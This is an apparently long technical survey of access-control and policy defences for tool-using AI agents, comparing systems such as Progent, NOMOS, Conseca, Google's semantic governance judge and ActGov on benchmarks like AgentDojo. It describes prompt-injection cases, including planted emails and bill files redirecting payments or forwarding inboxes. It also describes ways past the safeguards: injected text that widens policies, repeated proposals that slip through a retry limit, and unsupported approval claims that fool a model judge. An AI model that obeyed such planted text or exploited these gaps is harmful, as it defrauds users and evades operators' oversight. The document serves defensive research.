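The Conseca system gives the policy-writing model the user's request, the tools' documentation and a few facts that the developer has chosen to trust, such as the user's name and known email addresses. The model never receives the contents of emails or files, so text planted there can't influence the policy. For each tool, the model specifies whether the agent may use it and what the arguments must look like, and gives a reason in plain English that a person can check.

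In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer any urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send email only from Alice's account, to addresses at her company, and with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting anything. This blocks most misuse but is a little too narrow. If a colleague writes about an emergency with the subject "Server down", a reply with the subject "Re: Server down" would fail the check.

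Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype of Conseca on 20 office tasks, running each five times. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks without a policy and 12.0 with Conseca. A fixed policy that forbade only deletion allowed 12.2, but it didn't stop the agent from following instructions in a planted email to forward messages about security flaws. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had told the agent to carry out any actions requested in the urgent emails. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is thin because the researchers wrote the tasks themselves and tested only one planted email.

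When a user says "do what my manager's email asks", the right permissions depend on an email that the policy-writing model isn't allowed to read. Tsai and Bagdasarian call this a fundamental limitation. The other fundamental limitation they name is that a policy can be no better than the model's understanding of what the user wants.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that an agent under an attacker's control could work out what the policy probably allows, then do harm through a series of permitted steps. Conseca can't detect this because it judges each call separately. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge the gap, noting that a flood of emails is harmful even though one email is harmless.

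### Progent's rules

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) let a model revise the policy as the agent learns more. Each rule allows or forbids one tool, with conditions on its arguments. The system refuses any call that matches no rule.

Rules also have priorities. The engine tries higher-priority rules first, and tries prohibitions before permissions when priorities are equal. A permission can therefore override a lower-priority prohibition, which can't happen in Cedar.

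Two checks help people who write these rules by hand. One confirms that each condition suits the type of its argument. The other uses a solver to warn the author when two rules for the same tool could apply to the same call. It would flag the conflicting refund rules for gold customers, for example, but would not detect that an individual rule is too broad.

For each new task, a model reads the request and writes the initial policy. Its instructions tell it to leave out tools the task doesn't need, and to restrict an argument only if the request gives explicit information about it. Suppose a user asks a banking agent to pay $98.70 to account 44170032 for electricity. Following those instructions, the model might write this policy, shown here in simplified form:

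```
allow send_money when {
    recipient == "44170032" and amount == 98.70
}
```

The agent can make that payment and do nothing else. If it reads an instruction in a message to change the account password or pay someone else, and tries to follow it, the engine blocks the call. The simpler list of permitted tools, which did well in the comparison with FORGE, could only allow payments to everyone or to no one.

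### Changing the policy during a task

Many requests say less than this one. In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The policy changes as follows:

1. At first, the agent may only search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. A model proposes adding the tools for reading email, looking up Slack details and posting to Slack. This widens the policy, so it needs approval.
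3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is `alice`. The model proposes limiting posts to that name, and the change takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The policy contains no permission to send email. Even if the planted text persuades the model to propose one, the change has to wait for approval.

A solver decides which changes need approval. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A change from *P* to *P*′ can take effect automatically if

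*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

The solver tests this in much the same way that Cedar's solver compares two versions of a rule set. Swapping one permission for another must also count as widening, because it allows something new.

This ensures that the agent's permissions can only shrink unless somebody approves an increase, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. The developer can refuse all requests for more permissions, approve them all, or send them to a person to decide. Approving them all gives up the protection.

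In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy changes needed approval, but those decisions are the difficult ones. In the example, the genuine request to post on Slack and the planted request to forward the inbox both come from emails, and the person approving has to tell them apart.

### Results on AgentDojo

Shi and colleagues report that generated policies cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. Yu and colleagues, who built NOMOS, cite the study's second version as finding that hand-written policies cut the rate to zero, and that agents with generated policies completed 76.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 79.4% without a defence.

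An earlier version of the Progent study shows how much policy changes during a task matter. It used GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. The last two rows cover all four AgentDojo settings together.

| Setting | Measure | No defence | Initial policy only | Policy with changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | Ordinary task success | 95.2% | 61.9% | 90.5% |
| Slack | Attack success rate | 80.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
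| Banking | Ordinary task success | 87.5% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| Banking | Attack success rate | 45.8% | 9.7% | 2.8% |
| All four | Ordinary task success | 79.4% | 70.1% | 76.3% |
| All four | Attack success rate | 41.2% | 3.8% | 2.2% |

On Slack, changing the policy during a task mostly helped the agent finish work that the initial policy had blocked, because the agent often has to read something before it knows which tools it needs. In banking, it also improved security, because the initial policies were often too broad and the model could narrow them later.

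Attackers can also exploit a model's ability to change the policy. Shi and colleagues added a line to the planted text that told the model to update the policy and permit the attacker's tools. This raised the attack success rate in banking from 2.8% to 12.5%, though the average across all four settings rose only to 4.0%. Weaker models were much easier to fool. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote the banking policies, the attack success rate was 2.1% if it wrote only the initial policy and 31.9% if it could also change it. The approval step in the newer version should stop many such attacks if the approver refuses them.

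The extra model calls take time. In the earlier version, an average task took 13.25 seconds, of which the agent itself used 4.5. Writing the initial policy took 1.55 seconds and changing it took 7.2. Checking the agent's calls against the policy took about two milliseconds.

Some attacks stay within the permissions a task needs. Shi and colleagues give the example of a seller who tricks the agent into preferring one product when the user asked it to choose among several. Progent can't stop this kind of attack, or one that only changes what the agent writes to the user.

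### A comparison with standing rules

Yu and colleagues ran Progent and NOMOS on AgentDojo's banking tasks. For NOMOS, they wrote a one-page security policy and compiled it into three rules:

- The agent may send money only to someone the user has named or who appears in the account's transaction history.
- It may set a new password only if the user supplied it.
- It may not make a change that nothing in the user's own messages asks for.

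These rules stay the same whatever the user requests. Each defence faced 288 attacked runs and 48 ordinary ones.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Task success under attack | Task success without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent, generated policies | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS, standing rules | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

The standing rules did better on all three measures, but a competing system's developers ran the test, which covers only 16 banking tasks. The difference between Progent and NOMOS under attack is statistically significant, but their difference in ordinary task success could be due to chance.

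The choice of model probably worsened Progent's results. Gemma 4, an open model with 26 billion parameters, ran the agent and also wrote Progent's policies. Shi and colleagues had found that weaker models write poor policies, and recommended stronger ones. The same small model compiled the NOMOS rules, but from a banking policy that people had written and that Yu and colleagues had revised after seeing it block ordinary work on these same tasks. Yu and colleagues could test only Progent's generated policies, because its public code doesn't include the hand-written ones.

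The zero also leaves out some unwanted payments. In eight of the 288 attacked runs, the agent responded to planted text by paying someone already in the transaction history. The standing rules allowed these payments, which totaled $710, and AgentDojo didn't count them as successful attacks because the attacker's goal was a different payment.

### Paying a bill that names the account

Progent let through 16 attacks, all involving requests that didn't name the recipient's account. Nine involved a request to pay a bill "like last month", three involved a request to pay the bill in the file `bill-december-2023.txt`, and four involved requests to refund or send someone a difference.

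Take the request to pay the bill in the file. Under Progent's instructions, the model can restrict which file the agent reads, but it has no account number to put in the payment rule:

```
allow read_file  when { file_path == "bill-december-2023.txt" }
allow send_money when { true }
```

The agent opens the file and finds a planted message, supposedly from the user, telling it to send money to another account before paying the bill. The payment rule accepts any account, so the engine lets the transfer through.

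Monotonic confinement doesn't help here, because the initial policy already allows the attacker's payment. Narrowing the policy after the agent reads the file might help, if the model picks the real account number. But if the planted text leads the model to choose the attacker's account, the solver will approve that change automatically, since allowing one account is narrower than allowing all accounts.

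The standing rules block payment to the attacker's account because the user didn't name it and it isn't in the transaction history. NOMOS refused all 37 attempts to pay the attacker in the tasks where Progent had failed. However, the real account number for this bill also appears only in the file, so the same rules block the legitimate payment. FORGE's provenance rules have the same problem with a new supplier.

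The standing rule works better for the bill to be paid "like last month." The right recipient should already be in the bank's payment history, so the rule can allow that payment and still block the attacker's. The user's request doesn't name the recipient, and a policy written from the request alone can't use the bank's records to identify them.

### Adapting to the task or fixing rules in advance

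Standing rules work well in banking because most users either name the recipient or have paid that person before. On Slack, tasks often depend on something the agent has read. A user may ask it to summarise an article that a colleague posted and send the summary to the team. A rule that accepts only links and recipients the user has named would block the agent from fetching that article, just as it would block an attacker's page.

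Yu and colleagues wrote a similar one-page policy for Slack, and the compiled rules cut the attack success rate from 70.5% to zero but also cut ordinary task success from 90.5% to 14.3%. In the earlier tests by Shi and colleagues, Progent kept ordinary task success at 90.5% while letting through 1.0% of attacks. The agents ran on different models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap in task success is large enough that the difference in approach probably explains much of it.

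The choice between standing rules and policies written for each task therefore depends on how well an organisation can predict its agent's work. Tsai and Bagdasarian accept that an agent with a narrow purpose may need only conventional access rules. A shop's refund limit is the same for every customer, so having a model rewrite it for each conversation would add cost and a chance of error. The shop can also review a standing rule before anyone relies on it, whereas nobody is likely to read thousands of policies that each last a few seconds. For a general office assistant, standing rules meant to cover every purpose would probably either allow too much or block most of the work.

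Both groups of researchers suggest combining the two. In Progent, a company can write general rules that hold for every task, and the model can add permissions for the current one. If *S* is the set of calls that the standing rules permit and *T* the set that the task's policy permits, the safest combination allows only

*S* ∩ *T*

If each call must pass both the company's policy and the generated one, a mistake in the generated policy can't allow a call that the company forbids. In Progent, the company should write its limits as prohibitions with the highest priority, so that a generated permission can't override them. But requiring both policies causes more false blocks, because either one can refuse a legitimate call.

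Combining them doesn't get the bill paid, since the standing rule still refuses the new account. The agent could ask the user to confirm the account number. Yu and colleagues included a confirmation rule in their first banking policy, but removed it because each AgentDojo task is a single instruction and nobody is there to answer. A real customer could answer, but would have to compare the number with an earlier bill or call the supplier to know whether it was genuine.

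## Plain-language rules judged by a language model

With Google's semantic governance policies, people write the rules in ordinary English and a language model applies them to each call. In Conseca and Progent, by contrast, a model writes the rules and a fixed program applies them. Google's feature has been in preview since 20 November 2026, according to *Google Adds a Safety Check That Reads Every AI Agent Action* (Faisal, 2026).

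Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes a gateway that sits between the agent and its model, so it receives the model's response before the agent does. If the response contains a tool call, the gateway sends the call to a policy engine, along with the company's rules, the user's request, the conversation so far and the list of tools. A model judge then makes two checks:

1. Does the call match what the user asked for?
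2. Does it comply with the rules for this agent and tool?

If the call passes both, the response reaches the agent unchanged. Otherwise the engine replaces it with a refusal. AWS's service translates an English sentence into Cedar once, before the rule takes effect, while Google's judge works from the English sentence each time it evaluates a call.

### Three calls by a finance agent

Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes Google's example of an agent with tools for finding and reading files on a shared drive, sending email and deleting drafts. A single policy allows unreleased quarterly results to be sent only to company addresses until the earnings release, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority."

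First, an employee asks the agent to send the preliminary results to the company's controller. The employee requested the email and the address is internal, so the engine allows it.

The employee then asks the agent to email the same results to an outside investor, with a copy to a personal Gmail account. The email matches the request but breaks the policy. Faisal notes that the engine refuses the whole email rather than just removing the personal copy.

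In the third case, the agent reads a planning document containing a hidden instruction to delete the drafts in a Forecasts folder. The policy covers only the sharing of results, so it doesn't apply. The engine blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

A Cedar rule could easily compare the recipient's address with the company's domain, but it is harder to tell whether an email contains unreleased results. A rule that checked only the address would also stop the agent from inviting the investor to lunch. FORGE or Tether could track the results from their source file, but only if somebody had labelled that file. A model judge may recognise the figures in the email without any label. A standing ban on deletions would have prevented the deletion, but it would also have stopped the agent from clearing out old drafts at an employee's request.

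### Why a company might prefer a judge

Many rules depend on what somebody meant. The airline's rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it was hard to enforce with a fixed check, but a capable model can usually tell a customer who wants compensation from one who mentions it only to decline. The model can also take the conversation into account, which many of the airline's other requirements depend on.

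Compliance staff can write and change these rules themselves, without waiting for a developer. Nobody has to translate the rules into code, a step that introduced the many mistakes described in earlier sections. But a model has to interpret the rules on every call. If it misreads one, the administrator can reword it but can't prove that the new wording will always work, whereas a reviewer who finds an error in a Cedar rule can correct it once.

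The strongest argument for using a language model as the judge is probably that it can consider the user's purpose. An agent can keep its deletion tool and use it only when the user wants something deleted. UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* traces Google's engine to the design by Tsai and Bagdasarian that underlies Conseca. Conseca kept the contents of emails and files away from the model that wrote its policies, but Google's judge reads the conversation history. If that history includes tool results, an attacker can try to mislead the judge with text planted in a document.

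Purpose is also hard to judge when the request is vague. In another of Google Cloud's examples, a user named Jordan tells an agent to read new emails each morning and "process what you can". A planted email contains an instruction to forward all incoming mail to a stranger. Forwarding the mail is clearly outside Jordan's request, but a fake invoice might look like something to process.

### What Google warns about

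Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat, quoted by Help Net Security, warns that verdicts may vary because they come from a language model. She recommends testing the policies in "dry run" mode, which logs each verdict without blocking anything, and using them alongside other controls.

Sehrawat also says that the agent's instructions should include any fact a policy depends on, such as the earnings date, because the judge bases its decisions on the conversation, those instructions and the policies. If the company postpones its earnings release and nobody updates the date, the judge may let the results out early. A fixed rule could read the date from the company's records.

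Relying on the conversation causes a more serious problem in an example from Google Cloud's *Best practices*, where a rule forbids starting a marketing campaign without explicit approval from a manager. The engine refuses the first attempt because the conversation mentions no approval. The user then writes that a vice president has approved the $50,000 budget, and the engine allows the campaign, even though the only evidence of approval is the claim of the user who wants to spend the money. A Dogwood rule that required a successful response from an approval tool would be much harder to bypass with an unsupported claim.

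The same guide recommends exact limits, such as $50, instead of words like "reasonable", and wording that matches the tool's arguments. This is sensible advice, but ordinary code could often apply a rule written this way exactly. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* shows a sample log in which the judge uses 1,859 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, to approve one refund, and its checks include the length of the order number.

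The engine doesn't check streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece as the model writes them. Google Cloud says a streamed call produces either an error or no verdict, and tells customers to turn streaming off. The engine also gives no verdict if the agent reaches its model through a web path missing from the gateway's settings. A company therefore has to confirm that the engine gives verdicts for every governed agent, since an unchecked call may still run.

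Google plans to test the feature on AgentDojo, according to Faisal. Until it does, the evidence on model judges comes from other systems.

### The same decisions made three ways

*ToolGuardian* turns evidence about tools into structured facts, such as which data a tool reads and whether it contacts outside services. It then compares three ways of making decisions from the same facts: a set of logic rules, a conventional program with hand-written conditions (the "heuristics"), and gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model.

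The test had 20 scenarios, 12 with one call and eight with several. In one scenario, an agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub. Either step is acceptable alone, but together they could send the records outside the company. The last two rows below show the results after the experimenters removed some of the guidance.

| Decision-maker | Correct decisions | Wrongly blocked | Wrongly allowed |
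|---|---|---|---|
| Logic rules | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Heuristics | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Model with full instructions | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Model without explicit rules | 15 of 20 | 4 | 1 |
| Heuristics without rules on combinations | 16 of 20 | 0 | 4 |

The perfect scores are weak evidence, because there were few scenarios and the same people designed them together with the rules. The drop to 15 is more informative, because the model had the same facts both times but made five mistakes once its instructions no longer spelled out which permissions and combinations mattered. A company that uses a judge should state such combinations in its policy rather than rely on the model to work them out.

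In the trial, the model also didn't have to work out the facts from a conversation, which is the hardest part of Google's task. Even so, each decision used about 3,300 tokens, while the logic solver's running cost was negligible.

In a second test, the three methods had to decide which of 16 tools a company should admit, when half of the tools secretly did something harmful. Given only the tools' descriptions, the model rejected none of the eight harmful tools, though it issued warnings about five. The logic rules rejected five harmful tools and five harmless ones. Adding facts about what each tool did in a trial run made more difference than the choice of method, and all three methods then reached 88% accuracy.

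These results are kinder to the model than the Tether comparison, in which a judge given Tether's policy missed 37 of 344 harmful runs.

### The time a judge takes

PolicyGuard, built by Kang and colleagues, falls between Google's approach and a fixed policy. It turns a written policy into a checklist for each tool. Whenever the agent tries to change a record, a model reads the whole conversation and works through the checklist.

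Yu and colleagues rebuilt this judge to compare it with NOMOS. Over 250 simulated airline conversations, the judge made only 347 model calls, about 1.4 per conversation, yet the average conversation took 74% longer. The fixed checks in NOMOS needed no model calls and took microseconds. Yu and colleagues were testing a rival to their own system, and their version of the judge may have been slower than the original. Some of the extra time may also have come from the agent trying again after a refusal.

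PolicyGuard's judge reportedly becomes less accurate when it runs on a different model. A company that changes the judge's model should therefore retest its policies, even if their text hasn't changed.

A company can limit the cost by sending only some calls to a judge. Google lets customers apply a rule to a single tool and turn off the check on the user's intent. Customers can also keep their existing access controls, which a semantic policy doesn't override. If a refund has to pass both a fixed $200 limit and the judge, a $900 refund is blocked even if the judge wrongly approves it.

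### Letting the model report facts

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) limits the model to reporting facts about a proposed call and uses fixed rules to decide whether to allow it.

Before each call, software fills in a form. Code supplies most of the entries, such as whether the tool sends data outside and whether the task permits that tool. The model supplies the entries that require reading, and has to choose each answer from a fixed list. For an argument such as an account number, it reports two main things:

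- Its role, for example the recipient of a payment or a new collaborator on a software project.
- Its origin. The options are the user's explicit request, a trusted document, the context of the task, untrusted injected content, the model's own invention, or unknown.

A rule can then refuse any payment whose recipient came from injected content. Since every entry has a limited number of possible values, a solver can check the rules against all possible forms before anyone uses them. Let *r* be a form and *v* the decision to allow or refuse. The solver looks for values that satisfy

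Policy(*r*, *v*) ∧ ¬Safe(*r*, *v*)

which would mean that the rules can produce a decision that breaks a safety requirement. If no such values exist, the rules meet that requirement for every form.

But the proof doesn't check whether the form is accurate. In the earlier example, a bill contains a planted message with the attacker's account number. If the model records the number's origin as injected content, the rules refuse the payment. But the model might record the origin as a trusted document because the user named that file. If the rules accept recipients from trusted documents, they then allow the payment, and the proof still holds.

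An attacker therefore no longer needs to persuade a judge to approve a payment, but one wrong entry can have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues measured the system's overall results but not how often the entries were right. Inferring provenance was a weak point of PACT, a similar system described in the section on email.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to draft and refine the rules in ten rounds, with people reviewing the results. They developed the rules on half of the attack cases from AgentDojo and tested them on the other half, then did the same with AgentDyn, a benchmark of longer tasks in which legitimate work often depends on instructions from third parties. They also tried each set of rules on the benchmark it wasn't written for. These are the results with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent:

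| Tested on | Rules developed on | Task success without attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | No rules | 87.8% | 6.1% |
| AgentDojo | AgentDojo | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | AgentDyn | 22.4% | 0.0% |
| AgentDyn | No rules | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn | AgentDyn | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| AgentDyn | AgentDojo | 10.0% | 0.0% |

The rules stopped almost every attack on the benchmark they were written for, though the agent completed moderately fewer tasks. They also stopped every attack on the other benchmark, but mostly by preventing the agent from doing its job. A company would probably have to develop new rules whenever it gave its agent a substantially different kind of work.

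Human review also seems to matter. When three models developed the AgentDyn rules without it, in five rounds and with less data, the best model's rules allowed 53.3% of ordinary tasks, and the other two models' rules allowed only about 30%.

Zhang and colleagues also ran Progent with the same agent. On AgentDyn, it completed only 21.7% of ordinary tasks, and 1.4% of attacks succeeded. On AgentDojo, it completed 81.6% of ordinary tasks, more than ActGov, and 0.8% of attacks succeeded. The comparison gives ActGov an advantage because ActGov learned from half the benchmark beforehand, while Progent writes its policy from each request.

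### Combining a probability threshold with code

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a "decision gate" called JevAct, which divides the checks by where the evidence is. Code reads the company's records, and a model judge answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation. Another model prepares the code and the questions in advance from the written policy.

The judge, Kev, is a decision model. It doesn't write an explanation, but returns a probability for each possible answer. The gate counts an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less. Let *pᵢ* be the probability of "yes" for question *i*, and let *aᵢ* be true if *pᵢ* > 0.05. Let *V* be the set of violations that the code finds, and *R* the rule that combines the answers. The gate sends a call back to the agent if

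*V* ≠ ∅ or ¬*R*(*a*₁, …, *aₙ*)

Suppose an airline customer asks what it would cost to cancel a booking, and the agent cancels it. The code can check how long ago the customer booked and whether the ticket qualifies, but not whether the customer wanted to cancel, so Kev estimates the probability that the customer asked for the cancellation. The gate sends the call back if the probability is 3% but lets it through at 20%, even though the customer probably didn't ask to cancel.

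With this threshold, false blocks are rare but many errors get through. In a replay of 260 airline changes, Kev flagged two of the 159 correct changes and 32 of the 101 wrong ones. A perfect judge would still have missed 42 of the wrong changes, because they broke none of the rules the questions checked. The questions came from the airline's policy, and a change can follow that policy without being the one the customer wanted.

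*Think Before You Act* also measured what each part contributes, with GPT-4.1 attempting each airline task once:

| Check before each change | Task success |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Kev's questions only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and Kev's questions | 72.0% |
| Send every change back once, whatever it is | 50.0% |

The code accounts for most of the gain. Adding Kev to the code added four points, which is only two of the 50 tasks and could easily be chance. The code's first version wrongly flagged 11.3% of correct changes, and a round of repairs reduced that to 1.4%.

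The last row suggests that GPT-4.1 benefited from accurate objections, not just from a second chance. With gpt-oss-120b, however, sending every change back once raised the share of tasks completed on all three attempts from 32% to 42%, the same gain as the full gate.

In telecom tasks, the gate also checks whether an agent is giving up before it has tried the required repairs. All eight agents improved, and the share of tasks they completed on all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points. But the gain disappeared in a test where a different model played the customer, so it may not carry over to real callers.

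Kev cost an estimated 0.17 cents per airline task, compared with 2.31 cents when GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model, answered the same questions. The agents did about equally well with either judge.

However, JevAct can't enforce a firm limit. It sends a call back at most twice, then runs the agent's next proposal without checking it, even if the code had found a definite violation. This keeps an honest agent from getting stuck when the gate wrongly rejects a call, but it also lets a hijacked agent get a forbidden call through by proposing it three times. A company could keep the retry limit for Kev's objections and make the code's refusals final, but any remaining error in the code would then block legitimate work until somebody fixed it.

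## Keeping policies current as tools and rules change

A correct policy can become wrong without anyone editing it. The shop may lower its refund limit, or a payment provider may rename an argument, and the engine will keep applying the old rules.

AWS Greenlight, which AWS released as a preview on 1 December 2026, helps companies revise their rules as well as write them. According to Help Net Security, it works as follows:

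1. Greenlight denies the agent every tool and network destination by default, and the company's team decides which ones to allow.
2. The team chooses source material, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. A language model drafts rules from it.
3. Automated reasoning flags conflicting rules and looks for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access.
4. Before accepting a change, the team can see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block.
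5. Greenlight deploys the approved rules to AgentCore's gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents.
6. Later, the team can supply records of recent activity, and Greenlight proposes updates for people to approve.

It can also propose new rules when an agent gains access to new tools and data, according to Millward (2026) in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*.

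AWS presents the proofs as a replacement for repeated testing. In *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, Wheatley (2026) reports AWS's argument that companies will have to test each rule only once, because a rule that passes will hold in any situation. This is true only until the company's tools or rules change. The proof covers a model of those tools and rules, so adding a tool or a rule requires a new proof.

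In *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, an article in the Czech technology magazine Computertrends, Shawn Bice of AWS cautions that a proof applies only to what the organisation has specified and modelled. He also declined to estimate how much time and money a company would need to turn its policies into rules. Legal and finance teams may have requirements that contradict each other. Greenlight can expose the contradiction, but people have to settle it.

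### Which changes anybody notices

An outdated rule may block a legitimate call or silently allow one the company no longer wants. The table lists the likely failures for the shop's refund agent and assumes default deny unless noted otherwise.

| What changes | Likely failure | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The shop raises its refund limit | False block | Complaints, or a review of refused calls |
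| The shop lowers its refund limit | Silent permission | Comparing the rule with the current manual |
| A tool's argument gets a new name, and the rule is a permission | False block | Checking the rules against the new schema |
| A tool's argument gets a new name, and the rule is a prohibition | Silent permission | Checking the rules against the new schema |
| A tool gains an argument | Silent permission | Rereading every rule for that tool |
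| The agent gains a tool | False block, or silent permission if unmatched calls run | A list of tools that no rule covers |
| The agent takes on new work | False block | A trial run without enforcement |
| The agent stops doing some of its old work | Silent permission | Looking in the logs for permissions that nothing uses |
| Somebody adds an exception | Silent permission | Comparing the old and new versions |

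Changes to the business rule are the hardest for software to detect. Suppose the shop lowers its refund limit from $200 to $100 and nobody updates the policy. The old rule still matches the schema and conflicts with nothing, so Cedar's checks pass. The tests also pass because they use the old limit. The engine then approves $150 refunds until somebody compares the rule with the manual. That comparison is easier if each rule comes with the sentence it was based on, as in NOMOS and AWS's Dogwood service, because whoever edits the sentence can then find the rule.

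Another option is to keep facts that change out of the rule. The AI SDK documentation describes policies that read roles and lists of approved values from outside data, which a company can update without redeploying its application. A refund limit could be stored the same way. The shop would still have to update it, but one edit could change the limit everywhere.

Keeping policies current becomes a lot of work when the rules come from many places. LoanLogics, a mortgage technology company that plans to use Greenlight, wants its agents to follow thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks. Each of these bodies can change its requirements without consulting the others. Millward writes that the research firm International Data Corporation has suggested consultants could build packs of rules for regulated industries. A supplier could then revise one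 pack for many customers, though each customer would still have rules of its own.

Changes to tools are easier to catch if someone runs the checks whenever a tool changes, not only when a rule does. A schema check will find a renamed argument but won't flag a new one. If the refund tool gains an optional `currency` argument, the rule `amount <= 200` remains valid, but it now allows a refund of £200, which is worth more than $200. The old tests still pass because they don't cover currency.

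Developers can't write rules in advance for tools that an agent discovers automatically. To handle these tools, the AI SDK offers a wrapper that applies a fixed decision to every tool without a matching rule. By default, the wrapper asks a person whether to allow the call, but the developer can set it to refuse or allow the call instead.

When an agent takes on new work, its existing rules mostly cause false blocks, as ActGov's rules did on the benchmark they weren't written for. But when an agent stops doing something, the old permission remains and nobody has a reason to complain. If the shop stops selling gift cards, for example, the agent may keep a tool that issues them. The team could search the logs for permissions that no call has used in months, although the search would also turn up tools that are still needed, such as one for the annual stock count.

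A rule that is wrong for a small share of customers can do a lot of harm when an agent handles many requests. Bice calculates that an airline agent handling 100,000 booking changes a day with a 1% error rate could strand 1,000 passengers. An outdated rule that affected 1% of requests could do similar damage, and would fail the same kind of passenger every day until someone corrected it.

### An added condition that loosens a rule

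Exceptions tend to arrive one at a time, often after a complaint, and it can be hard to tell from reading an edit whether it makes a policy stricter. AWS gives an example with a bulk discount. The original rule allows the discount on orders of at least 50 items unless the order includes a limited-edition product. Somebody then adds a second condition, on quantity, to the `unless` clause. The rest of the rule stays the same, and the clause becomes:

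```cedar
unless { context.input.orderQuantity > 200 &&
         context.input.productTypes.containsAny(["limited_edition"]) };
```

The new version has more conditions, so it looks stricter. Write *q* for the quantity and *L* for "the order includes a limited-edition product". The two versions allow the discount when

- old: *q* ≥ 50 ∧ ¬*L*
- new: *q* ≥ 50 ∧ ¬(*L* ∧ *q* > 200)

To find what the edit newly allows, the solver looks for an order that satisfies the second formula but not the first. Such an order must contain at least 50 items and include a limited-edition product, because the old version already allowed orders of that size without one. Since *L* is true, the new version allows the order only if *q* is at most 200. The edit therefore adds the discount for every limited-edition order of 50 to 200 items, including AWS's example of an order for 73.

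The solver also looks for a discount that the old version allows and the new one denies. It finds none, because both versions allow discounts on any order without a limited-edition product. It reports that the new policy is "more permissive" for discounts and "equivalent" for refunds, which the edit didn't touch. If the author meant to keep the ban on limited editions and also stop discounts on very large orders, the two conditions should have been joined with "or".

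Greenlight's preview of the calls that a change would block would be empty here, because the new version blocks nothing that the old one allowed. A replay that also listed newly allowed calls would help only if some customer had already asked for a discount on a limited-edition order of that size, whereas the solver covers every possible order.

An organization could decide who has to review a policy change based on whether it narrows or widens the agent's permissions. Progent does something similar when it applies narrower permissions automatically and holds wider ones for approval. But a change that only narrows a standing policy also needs a check, because it can block legitimate work. Replaying successful conversations, as NOMOS does, is a good way to find such cases.

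AWS offers the comparison as an open-source command-line tool. Cedar's analysis doesn't support Dogwood's conditions on earlier calls, so the tool can't compare two versions of a daily spending cap written that way. It also needs two versions, so it can't flag the $200 limit that nobody remembered to edit.

### Trying a change before enforcing it

In AWS's AgentCore, a company can test a policy on real calls without enforcing it by setting the policy engine to "LOG_ONLY" mode. The AI SDK calls this "shadow mode" and recommends keeping it on until the policy would deny, or hold for a person to review, only the calls that the team wants it to stop.

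Trial runs are good at finding false blocks, but they can weaken security. In shadow mode, the AI SDK treats every call as approved. This removes no protection if an agent has never had a policy. But if the shop replaces its old refund policy with a revised one in shadow mode, it has no refund limit until the trial ends. The old version should stay in force while the new one only logs its decisions.

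The switch that ends the trial can also fail. In the documentation's example, the software enforces the policy only if a server setting is "true". If an engineer moves the agent to a new server and forgets the setting, the log will record that the policy would have denied a $900 refund, but the shop will still pay it. The log holds both the policy's decision and what the software did, so an alert whenever they differ would expose the mistake.

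However, the log may be incomplete. The AI SDK prioritizes enforcement over logging, so a broken logger can't block a call, and the agent can keep working without a record. A company that needs a record of every decision can log from inside the approval step instead, which makes the call wait for the log.

Teams can also test a policy without running an agent. In Open Policy Agent's test framework, the test author writes an input and the decision it should produce, such as a denial for an attempt to publish code. These tests are quick enough to run on every edit. But because the input is written by hand, it can go out of date along with the rule. A test that submits `amount: 900` and expects a denial will still pass after the tool starts sending `refund_amount: 900`, which the rule no longer catches. Inputs copied from recent real calls would reveal the problem.

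### Rules learned from an agent's logs

Since writing and revising rules takes so much effort, it is tempting to let software learn them from what the agent already does. Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuardian*, built a system of this kind at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev. During a "staging" period, people give the agent ordinary requests while the system records its tool calls. The system then builds a policy in three steps:

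1. It draws a graph of the order in which the agent used its tools. Tool B may follow tool A if it did so directly in at least one recorded run.
2. It converts each call into a list of 150 numbers that represent its inputs, result and timing, along with the agent's stated reasoning. It then groups calls whose numbers are similar.
3. It turns each group into a rule. For numerical values such as processing time, the rule sets a range based on the recorded calls. For text such as a file path, the system looks for shared beginnings and endings and writes a pattern. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then merges overlapping patterns.

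If the groups for a tool produce the rules *R*₁ to *Rₖ*, the system allows a call when

(the graph permits this step) ∧ (*R*₁ ∨ … ∨ *Rₖ*)

so the call has to come at a permitted point in the run and match at least one group.

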